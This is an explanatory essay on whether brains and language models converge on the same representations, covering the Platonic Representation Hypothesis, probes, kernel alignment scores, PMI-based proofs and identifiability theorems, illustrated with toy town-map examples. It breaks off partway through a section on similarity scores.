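# Do brains and language models converge on the same representations? The arguments and the evidence

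## The claim, and what a shared representation could mean

Representational convergence is the idea that systems which learn from the same world come to encode it in the same way, even when they are made of different materials and learn differently. The idea appears in both neuroscience and machine learning, and maps are one of the clearest ways to test it. A rat's brain contains cells whose activity depends on where the rat is, so a researcher who records enough of them can work out its position. A language model, a program trained to predict text, turns the name of a town into a long list of numbers, from which a researcher can estimate the town's latitude and longitude. Both systems contain something a person can read as a map, but this doesn't establish that they represent location in the same way.

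If brains and language models represent the world alike in the ways that matter, neuroscientists can learn about brains by examining the insides of models, which is much easier than recording from living tissue. People who rely on language models would also have some reason to expect reasoning they would recognise. If the similarity comes only from how researchers interpret the representations, neither conclusion follows. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known recent version of the claim, that differently trained networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half of his field finds this obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

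### Maps in brains, and how a language model learns

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the phrase "cognitive map" in the 1940s to explain how rats learned their way around mazes. Scholars disagree about what he meant by it, and *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that reading his article through later psychology badly distorts it. Neuroscientists took up a more exact notion from O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), who defined a map as a set of places joined by the distances and directions between them. An animal with such a map can take any available route and can head for places it can't currently perceive. O'Keefe and Nadel located the map in the hippocampus, where O'Keefe had discovered place cells in 1971. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular location. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser and their students found grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal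 cortex, which fire at locations forming a hexagonal lattice. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared a Nobel Prize in 2014, and the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) mentions evidence from brain imaging and from patients undergoing neurosurgery that people have both kinds of cell. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) also proposed that people build spatial maps in one hemisphere and "semantic maps" in the other, and that the semantic maps help people understand and produce speech.

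A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers and joined by adjustable weights, often many billions of them. In training, the network reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next, and the process repeats over an enormous body of writing. The network starts with no senses, and nobody gives it a map or coordinates. But text contains many hints about where places are, such as which towns share a river, a county or a weather forecast, and the network predicts better if it learns to use them. Developers usually train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or solve problems, but it remains largely an imitation-trained system, meaning one trained to predict or reproduce what people write.

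### Four towns

Researchers disagree about what counts as a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) doubted that even the seven of them could agree on one concept. We can begin with the minimal sense, in which a representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a network or brain, written as a list of numbers, or vector.

Suppose four towns stand at the corners of a rectangle. Ashby lies 20 km north of Barton. Corley lies 40 km east of Ashby, and Denham lies 40 km east of Barton. Three imaginary networks, each with two units, respond to the towns' names as follows.

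| Town | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) | (−2, 10) |
| Barton | (−2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, −10) |
| Corley | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (2, 10) |
| Denham | (2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (2, −10) |

The individual units of networks A and B differ. The first unit follows east-west position in A and north-south position in B. But the distances between the representations of the towns are the same in both networks, with 2 between Ashby and Barton and 4 between Ashby and Corley. The two networks have the same representational geometry, which is the set of distances or similarities between the representations of many inputs, regardless of what the individual units do.

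A kernel is the table of similarities between every pair of inputs under one representation. Huh and colleagues define each entry as the inner product of two vectors, K(x, y) = f(x)·f(y), which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For Ashby and Barton, network A gives (−2)(−2) + (1)(−1) = 3, and network B gives (1)(−1) + (2)(2) = 3. The other entries also match. An alignment score measures how similar two such tables, or two sets of neighbours, are. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described it to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". One common score, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual kNN), is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. With k = 1, Ashby's nearest neighbour is Barton in both A and B, and the other three towns also have the same nearest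 neighbour in both, so the score is 1.

Network C has the same layout stretched tenfold from north to south. The stretch changes every town's nearest neighbour (Ashby's is now Corley), so the mutual kNN score between A and C is 0.

A linear probe is a simple predictor trained to read a property such as latitude from a network's activity. It multiplies each number in the activity vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For network C, a probe can use the first unit's value as the east–west position and a tenth of the second unit's value as the north–south position. It recovers the rectangle perfectly from C, as it does from A and B. A researcher using a probe would therefore report that A and C both contain the map, even though one using a neighbour score would report that they have nothing in common.

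Real networks have thousands of units, so a probe can have enough weights to fit a list of towns by luck, a problem that doesn't show up in the toy example. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) uses a standard safeguard, a penalty on large weights. Its probe minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the model's activity for each place name, Y the true coordinates and W the weights. The first term is the error and the second is the penalty. Researchers also test a probe on names they left out of the fitting. The weights W are part of the researcher's probe, and nothing in the network need correspond to them.

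### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for convergence between brains and language models runs like this.

1. Brains and language models learn from data that one and the same world produces.
2. Both are under pressure to capture the structure behind the data, because doing so serves many tasks at once and because resources are limited.
3. Few representations satisfy those pressures, and in the limit perhaps only one does. Capable systems will therefore end up with the same representation.
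4. Systems that represent the world in the same way will think about it in similar ways.

Huh and colleagues defend versions of the first three steps. They write that "the fundamental problem faced by brains and machines is the same", which is to extract the structure in images, text and sounds. They name three pressures: the number of tasks (fewer representations work for many tasks than for one), the size of the network (a larger network is more likely to reach the best solution) and the bias of deep networks towards simple solutions. The fourth step goes beyond their hypothesis, which is about representations.

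Each step has a weak point. A rat senses the world through its whiskers, nose, eyes and legs, while a model trained on text gets only what people chose to write down. Huh and colleagues concede that different senses may carry different information, as touch conveys a shape without its colour. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised three of the paper's four authors, argues in Quanta Magazine that much of what people see is hard to put into words, which is why they visit museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument about pressures to systems that must do well at many tasks, and a foraging rat and a text predictor have few tasks in common.

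The example of the four towns shows a difficulty with the third step. Any later stage that can rescale its input can use networks A and C equally well, so the task of locating towns gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The reason would have to come from something else, perhaps a penalty on high activity or a need to tolerate noise.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that brains and language models think alike because they share representations. Two systems may have the same representation and use it differently, just as two drivers may own the same road atlas while one plans routes with it and the other only looks up page numbers.

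### Four things that could be shared

"The same representation" can mean that two systems share the information an observer can decode from them, the geometry of their representations, the way they use the information, or the procedure that works on it. Baker and colleagues draw related distinctions between information that a state carries, information that is useful for the system's goals, information in a usable format, and information that the system does use.

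**Decodable information** is the least demanding sense of representation. On the loosest view that Baker and colleagues describe, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter version also requires the information to be in a form that is easy to extract. The signals leaving the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but they need a great deal of further processing before a simple decoder could extract it. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum is enough to extract it, but not whether anything inside the system computes that sum. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the brain of a rat searching a maze for food might carry easily decoded details of wall texture that have no bearing on the search.

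Alignment scores measure **geometry**, both between two models and between a model and a brain recording. The result depends on the choice of inputs, layer and score. It can also reflect structure that the network doesn't use. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, imagine appending a thousand random numbers to every vector in a network. A kernel-based score would fall, although later layers could ignore the additions. A low score can therefore exaggerate a difference, and a high score doesn't show what the network does with the shared structure. Mathematical arguments about geometry start with a task and a set of limits, then derive the form a code should take. They are task-constraint explanations, which explain a neural code as what a system must learn to do that task under those limits.

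To show that a system **uses** information, researchers need to intervene on that information, or at least link it to behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that can be decoded from information that later computations use. They cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. The usual test is to change the information and see what happens. In the four-town case, a researcher could alter a model's vector for Ashby until the probe placed it in the east, then ask the model which town is nearest to Ashby. If the answer changes from Barton to Corley or Denham, the model was using the position. If the answer stays the same, the model was not using the position, even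 though the researcher could decode it.

**Procedure** is the hardest to establish, because an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues note that silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, yet permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing disturbed circuits further along. Behavioural tests can also be inconclusive, since different procedures can produce the same score. O'Keefe and Nadel describe a rat that has learned to fetch food from the right arm of a T-shaped maze. It could be heading for a place in the room, turning right at the junction, or approaching an object near the food. Moving the start arm to the opposite side of the crosspiece separates the first two explanations, because a rat heading for the place now turns left, while a rat that still turns right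 ends up in the wrong arm. Language models need similar tests. If a model correctly says that Ashby is closer than Corley to Barton, it may have compared their positions or learned a sentence that gave the answer. Agreement between a person and a model is therefore evidence of a shared procedure only where the rival procedures would give different answers.

### Older versions of the argument

Huh and colleagues acknowledge drawing on convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories are getting closer to the truth. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, reconstructed the argument for this view in order to attack it: theories that are roughly true would tend to succeed, our theories do succeed, so they are probably roughly true. He replied mainly with examples from history. Theories of the aether and of phlogiston succeeded for a time although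 neither substance exists, and atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists dropped it, although atoms do exist. The same objection applies to networks, because several successful systems may agree on something that works but is wrong.

One realist answer to the historical record also applies here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts, Henri Poincaré held that relations survive when theories are replaced. Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappeared within Maxwell's theory, even though physicists had stopped reading them as descriptions of the aether. The claim that brains and models share a representational geometry is similarly modest, since it concerns the relations among the things represented and leaves open what any single unit stands for.

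The other obvious model is convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, under similar optical demands, though the vertebrate retina has its nerve fibres in front of the light-sensitive cells and the octopus retina has them behind. The comparison depends on separate origins, because a trait that two species inherited from a common ancestor is no evidence of convergence. A system trained to imitate people meets that condition poorly when it is compared with them. Human brains produced its training data, so it may have acquired any similar representations from that data.

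The idea that good neural networks learn similar representations is called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Bansal and colleagues contrasted it with a "snowflakes" scenario, in which equally good networks have incompatible representations. They tested it with model stitching, a method Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. Stitching joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a single simple layer, and measures how much performance drops. If all good networks are alike, the drop should be small, and lower layers from a better network should improve a worse one. Stitching tests more directly than a kernel comparison whether one network can use another's representations, because the upper layers have to compute their output from the representations they receive. But networks could all be alike because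 they share an architecture, a training method or the quirks of a dataset. The platonic hypothesis also requires that what they share reflects the world.

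## Mathematical arguments that learners of one world must agree

Huh and colleagues support the platonic representation hypothesis with an informal argument and a proof. They argue that training pushes capable networks towards similar representations. They prove that, in an idealised world, a common type of learner ends up with the same kernel whether it learns from images or from text. The proof holds only if every event has exactly one image and one description. The informal argument is more open to doubt, because a task restricts a network's outputs much more than its internal representations.

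### Three pressures and the contravariance principle

Training a network means searching the functions it could compute for one that makes few errors on the data, usually with some preference for simple functions. Huh and colleagues trace each of their three pressures toward convergence to a part of this search.

The number of tasks matters because each training example and each objective rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can use the average brightness of a picture, but if it also has to name the animals in the picture, brightness isn't enough. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as many tasks in one.

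The argument from size assumes that a best function exists. Two small networks may only be able to approximate it in different ways, whereas two large networks can both reach it. The argument also assumes that different training objectives favour the same representation.

A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which is a problem for the argument. Huh and colleagues answer that the bias towards simple solutions gets stronger as networks grow. Developers often strengthen this bias with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

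The argument about tasks has a precedent in the philosophy of neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021) called it the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. They compare sorting photographs into a thousand categories with telling apart two simple shapes on a grey background. Many different networks can tell the shapes apart, so success at that task is poor evidence that a network resembles a monkey's visual system. Success with the photographs is better evidence. They therefore advise neuroscientists to compare models and brains on difficult, realistic tasks.

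Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, and under their definition it is one. It implies that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but those solutions may still be very different networks. Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They add that developmental limits or historical accident may have shaped a brain structure, in which case a model trained on the same task may reveal little about it.

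Cao and Yamins expect the comparison with brains to work best when a network is just large enough for its task, while Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to agree more. Both can be right only if the bias towards simplicity removes the extra freedom that larger networks have.

### The derivation

Huh and colleagues then ask what representation the pressures lead to. They imagine a world made of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a description. They assume that each way of observing is deterministic and one-to-one, so an event always gives the same image and no two events give the same one.

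The learner in the proof is contrastive, meaning that it learns to distinguish positive pairs of observations, made close together in time, from negative pairs, drawn independently. It uses a function f to turn each observation into a vector, and scores how likely a pair (a, b) is to be positive by the inner product f(a)·f(b).

Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing a and b as a positive pair, let P(a) and P(b) be their overall probabilities, and let p be the share of training pairs that are positive. The pair then turns up as a positive with probability p·P(a, b) and as a negative with probability (1 − p)·P(a)·P(b). The best possible score is the logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers:

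f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

The first term on the right is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The other term is the same for every pair, so a perfectly trained learner's kernel equals PMI plus a constant.

In another common form of contrastive training, the learner has to pick the true partner b of an observation a out of a group. The extra term could then depend on a. But swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so the extra term must again be the same for every observation.

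The last step uses the one-to-one assumption that each event has its own image and its own description. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do two descriptions. The PMI is therefore the same for events, images and text, and the kernels of an image learner and a text learner differ by at most a constant. The squared distance between two vectors is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), so a constant added to every inner product cancels out, and the two learners have the same representational geometry.

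The exact result also requires unlimited data, perfect training and a PMI table that inner products can reproduce. Some tables don't qualify, such as those with a negative entry on the diagonal, because the inner product of a vector with itself can't be negative. Huh and colleagues prove that adding some constant to every entry fixes the table if the world is smooth enough, meaning roughly that different events co-occur at similar rates and each event co-occurs strongly with itself. They acknowledge that this condition is somewhat strict and suggest that it could be relaxed.

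### Four towns on a ring

A small example shows how a map can be recovered from counts alone. Four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order around a ring road, so A's neighbours are B and D. Each town accounts for a quarter of all observations. Given one member of a positive pair, the other is the same town with probability 0.5, each neighbouring town with probability 0.2 and the opposite town with probability 0.1. Dividing these probabilities by 0.25 and taking natural logarithms gives the PMI table.

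| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | −0.223 | −0.916 | −0.223 |
| B | −0.223 | 0.693 | −0.223 | −0.916 |
| C | −0.916 | −0.223 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| D | −0.223 | −0.916 | −0.223 | 0.693 |

A researcher can use the table's eigenvectors to draw a map. Each eigenvector is a list of four numbers, one for each town, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which this multiplication scales the list. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give the coordinates that best reproduce the table.

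Two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), share the largest eigenvalue, 1.609. With these as the horizontal and vertical coordinates, A lies at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). The towns lie on a circle in the right order, although the learner received only co-occurrences. The circle appears because co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two towns are around the ring, a property called translation symmetry.

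The two remaining eigenvalues are 0.223 and −0.669. The first lifts A and C slightly out of the plane relative to B and D. The second is a problem because a table of inner products cannot have a negative eigenvalue. The constant in the derivation solves this, since adding 0.17 to every entry raises the negative eigenvalue to just above zero and leaves the other three unchanged. In training, the constant would be large enough if 55% of the pairs were positive. The smoothness condition in the proof by Huh and colleagues would require each town to occur with itself at least 6.4 times as often as by chance. In this example, twice as often is enough, so their condition can be relaxed.

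### A test with colours

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real data by comparing three sources of information about colour. For images, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and computed the PMI from counts of which colours occurred within four pixels of each other. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and recorded the activity of two language models, one trained to fill in missing words and the other trained contrastively. For human perception, they used CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences.

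They then placed the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched each source as closely as possible, and rotated, shifted, scaled and flipped the results to line them up with CIELAB. The arrangements from images and from text were both roughly like the perceptual one. This alignment can't explain much of the match, because it adjusts only seven numbers (and a possible flip), while 20 colours in three dimensions have 60 coordinates. One of the language models was a word predictor, which the proof doesn't cover, so the pattern extends a little beyond the idealised case.

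Colour is a favourable test, though. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface and have similar colours, so counts of which colours appear near each other already roughly measure colour similarity. The text was written by people who can see, so the model may pick up human colour perception from its word statistics. The study is good evidence that co-occurrence can recover a perceptual space, but weaker evidence that different kinds of systems would independently arrive at the same one.

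### When the views lose information

If the one-to-one assumption fails, image and text learners can form different representations of the ring of towns. Suppose writers use a single word for both C and D. That word accounts for half of all observations. A and this word occur together with probability 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.075, compared with 0.125 by chance, so their PMI is log 0.6 = −0.511. B has the same PMI with the word. An image learner still places C opposite A and next to B, but a text learner has only three points, with A and B equally far from the third, so it cannot recover the ring. More text of the same kind would only make the estimate of −0.511 more precise.

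Using several names for one town does less harm than merging different towns under one name, which destroys the map. If writers choose between two names for A at random, each name has the same PMI with every other town as A had, so a learner gives both names the same position and still recovers the ring.

Even one-to-one naming isn't enough if people write about events at different rates than a camera records them. Suppose opposite towns are sporting rivals, and newspapers mention a town with its rival with probability 0.3 and with each neighbour with probability 0.1. Every town still has its own name, but the leading eigenvector is now (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 2.708, which groups A with C and B with D. The text learner has correctly learned the statistics of sports reporting, which differ from those of the road.

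Huh and colleagues accept that lossy observation limits their claim. They doubt that language can convey what it's like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a reviewer pointed out that an image would struggle to convey a belief in free speech, which is easy to put into words. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that two representations agree only up to a cap set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. In a preliminary test, language models aligned better with vision models when the captions were more detailed. The cap makes the hypothesis much harder to refute, since a low score could mean either that the models disagree or that their data had little in common.

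*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) offers a way to separate some of these causes. Different people describe the same picture differently, so a model's representation of one caption contains a part that depends on the scene and a part that depends on that caption. Kutlu shows that, under certain assumptions, linear CKA, a common alignment score that compares two whole kernels, is the product of three numbers: the alignment between the scene-related parts, the reliability of the image representation and the reliability of the text representation. If the image reliability is 1 and the reliability of a single caption is 0.7, two models that agree perfectly about the scene will score only 0.7. Averaging over many captions raises the text reliability towards 1.

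Averaging can recover details that some writers happened to leave out, but not distinctions that no writer makes. Kutlu notes that the method treats habits shared by all the captioners as part of the scene. If everyone uses one word for C and D, the corrected score still can't measure how well a text model represents the difference between them.

A similar theorem by Balestriero and LeCun, which Kutlu summarises, applies to networks that learn by predicting one observation's representation from another's. If each positive pair consists of two independent observations, or views, of the same scene, then networks trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation. The less of a representation the scene accounts for, the more the networks' representations must differ. Balestriero and LeCun interpret next-word prediction as this kind of learning with poor views,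 so the guarantee is weaker for language models.

Special-purpose systems are a separate exception. Huh and colleagues note that a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little. They allow that a narrow system may do best with a shortcut, or even with a representation detached from reality. The driver of a bus that always goes clockwise around the ring needs to know only which town comes next. A task may also fix only part of a code. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives a doughnut-shaped arrangement of grid-cell activity from the demands of navigation, but not the hexagonal firing of single cells.

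### Linear maps between models with the same output

Even when no information is lost, two networks may do the same task equally well and still represent their inputs differently. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result that partly resolves this difficulty for a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers.

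These models use two functions. One turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x). The other gives each possible next word y a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Suppose that two models, the second marked with a prime, give every word the same probability in every context. Dividing the probability of one word, y₁, by that of another, y₂, removes the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms leaves

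(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x)

This is one linear equation relating f(x) and f′(x). If the vectors have M dimensions, M pairs of words give M such equations. If the pairs are diverse enough for the equations to be independent, solving them shows that f′(x) = A·f(x) for a single invertible matrix A. Independence requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have that many; GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 word pieces and at most a few thousand dimensions.

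An invertible matrix can stretch a representation as well as rotate it. Networks A and C in the earlier example of towns on a rectangle differed by such a stretch. They contained the same decodable information but shared no nearest neighbours. So two language models with identical outputs could, in principle, have a mutual kNN score of 0. The theorem supports convergence in what a linear probe can find, but not in geometry.

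The contrastive learner in the platonic derivation has less freedom than a language model because it uses the same function f for both members of a pair. In a language model, an opposite change in g can undo a stretch of f. The contrastive learner has no separate g, so only rotations and reflections leave all its scores unchanged, and these preserve distances. Huh and colleagues' strong conclusion about kernels therefore depends a good deal on how their learner computes its scores.

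Real models never have exactly equal outputs. Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other as datasets and networks grew and training continued. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee nearly equivalent representations. They measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

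Their construction uses two classifiers whose inputs form one cluster for each label, with the clusters arranged differently in the second. The arrangement affects which label comes second in probability, because that depends on which clusters are neighbours. Making the label vectors longer makes both classifiers more confident, and when nearly all the probability goes to the right label, which label comes second has little effect on the KL divergence. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but a correlation-based measure of similarity between the representations, which has a maximum of 1, never rose above 0.001.

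Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In one classifier's representations, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another's, between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation measure was 0.55. This case is less extreme than the construction because the two classifiers often gave different probabilities, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The representations also had only two dimensions, which forces clusters into arrangements that a larger network could avoid.

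The same researchers found a stricter measure of closeness that does limit how different the representations can be. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so differences between very unlikely outputs still count. But the limit weakens as dimensions increase, and with 1,000 dimensions it rules nothing out unless the distance between the outputs is below 0.0005. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks produced closer outputs and more similar representations, which fits the claim that capacity promotes agreement.

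### Same function, different insides

Representations are less constrained in the middle layers of a network than at its output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every possible solution for two-layer linear networks, which compute y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. The middle representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes this representation to QW₁x but leaves the output the same.

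To show how much freedom this leaves, they took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged its middle-layer representations in the shape of an elephant. The network still did the task perfectly. They did the same with a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits, rearranging its responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any image in the training set.

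This exposes a gap in the argument from many tasks. Extra tasks rule out functions that can't do them, but each remaining function can still be computed internally in many ways. Braun and colleagues then asked which additional demands would remove this freedom. They found that requiring resistance to noise in the weights removed it, while requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the inputs did not.

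A network with one unit in each layer shows why noise in the weights favours small, balanced values. To copy its input, its two weights must multiply to 1, so they could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. If the input is 1, a small error in the second weight changes the output by the same amount in the first case and by ten times as much in the second. In the full linear network, the solutions that resist this noise best all have the same table of similarities, which the training data alone determine.

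This result supports part of the platonic argument, since weight decay also favours small weights and brains have to work with unreliable synapses. But keeping all the weights small gives similarities that mix the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs, while keeping the representations and the output weights small gives similarities that follow the hierarchy. Two systems could therefore both be economical, in different ways, and differ in geometry. Braun and colleagues conclude that agreement of this kind reflects an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and isn't a general principle.

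The elephants were deliberate constructions, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such differences. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks that had reached the same output in different ways. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each image came from a small network that computed a pixel's colour from its position. They trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method of making many small corrections to the weights. The second network's picture looked the same as the first's.

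Each unit responds to every position in the picture, so the researchers could display its activity as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units formed a patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing single weights in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the picture without a clear pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a "fractured entangled representation", because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces and mixes features that should be separate.

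The researchers also looked for the tidy features along other directions, in case the trained network contained them in a rotated form, and still found disorder. The experiment shows that networks with identical behaviour can be organised very differently inside, even when nobody intended it. It is weaker evidence about large models, because drawing one picture is a single narrow task and leaves out the pressure from many tasks. For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer suggestive examples of behaviour. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in newer models, and they don't claim that gradient descent must always produce fractured representations.

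Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since proved in *Contravariance Theory* that the freedom does disappear under certain conditions. They study networks in which each unit applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. That step puts a kink in the unit's response that a linear map can't remove. If linear maps match two networks both before and after such a step, the individual units that the task needs must also match, apart from their scale. For example, if a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least that many must have counterparts in the other network.

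They also prove that if a linear map matches two minimal networks at their last layer, then in nearly all cases the units in the earlier layers match too. A network is minimal, roughly, if no layer contains redundant units. This condition excludes networks like the one with the elephants, which had redundant units. It also excludes the patchwork skull, which used far more distinct patterns than the bred network needed for the same picture.

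The closer brains and large models are to minimal, the better the theorem applies to them. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that large models use much of their width and that evolution favours economical brains, but they leave both questions to future measurement. Even networks with matching units can have different kernels, because scaling up some units or adding copies of them changes the similarities between inputs. The theorem also concerns networks whose outputs already agree on the same task, whereas the platonic hypothesis covers systems trained on different tasks, such as recognising images and predicting text. Yamins and Nayebi describe the platonic hypothesis as "mostly empirically justified for now".

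## Similarity scores between models

The mathematical results don't settle whether trained networks learn similar representations, so researchers have also measured real models. They give two models the same inputs and compute a score for how alike the resulting representations are. Published scores range from below 0.01 to nearly 1, and much of the argument over the platonic hypothesis is about how to interpret them.

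### Three scores

Mutual kNN, the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, isn't zero even for unrelated models.

Suppose a researcher has 1,024 captioned pictures and sets k to 10. For each picture, the researcher uses a vision model to find the 10 nearest neighbours among the other 1,023 pictures, and a language model to find the 10 nearest neighbours of its caption among the other captions. If the two models had nothing in common, each item on the vision model's list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being on the language model's list. The expected overlap would be 10 × 10/1,023, or about 0.098 of an item, and dividing by k gives a chance score of about 0.0098. A score of 0.16 would mean that the lists share 1.6 items out of 10 on average, about 16 times as many as expected by chance.

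Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole kernels. The researcher first shifts each model's vectors so that their average is zero, then multiplies the two kernels entry by entry and adds up the products. If S(K, L) is this sum for kernels K and L, then

CKA = S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) · S(L, L))

The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Every pair of items counts towards it, including pairs of unrelated items.

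Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the distance between every pair of items in each model, then correlates the two lists of distances. The correlation often uses ranks, so that only the order of the distances matters.

The earlier example of four towns on a rectangle shows how much the scores can differ. Network B had the same geometry as network A, and network C had A's layout stretched tenfold from north to south.

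| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN (k = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.28 |
| RSA (ranked distances) | 1 | 0.5 |

The diagonals remain the longest distances in both A and C, so RSA still finds some agreement.

### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues first tested the representations of 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks they solved and computed mutual kNN within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while those that solved few varied more. But 49 of the 78 models had the same small architecture and training objective and differed only in their training images.

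The comparison between language and vision used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For each pair, the researchers compared every layer of the language model with every layer of the vision model and kept the highest score.

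Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Of the vision models, CLIP aligned best, as expected of a model trained on captions, but it lost some alignment after further training to classify images. Language models with higher alignment also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. But the highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

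The result in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" depended on how captions were represented and how similarity was measured. The paper averages the activity over all the words in a caption, because the activity at the last word alone gave no strong signal. It also reports that CKA, which was tried first, showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. It defends the switch to neighbours by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the paper's proof about PMI applies to every entry in the kernel, including the one for the orange and Bill Gates, and a neighbour score doesn't test most of those entries.

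### Width, depth and chance

Two random models that have never seen any data can get a similarity score above zero. Maria Brbić, who leads a machine-learning laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, says her group started by asking why (*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, EPFL, 2026). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) traced the problem to the size of the models.

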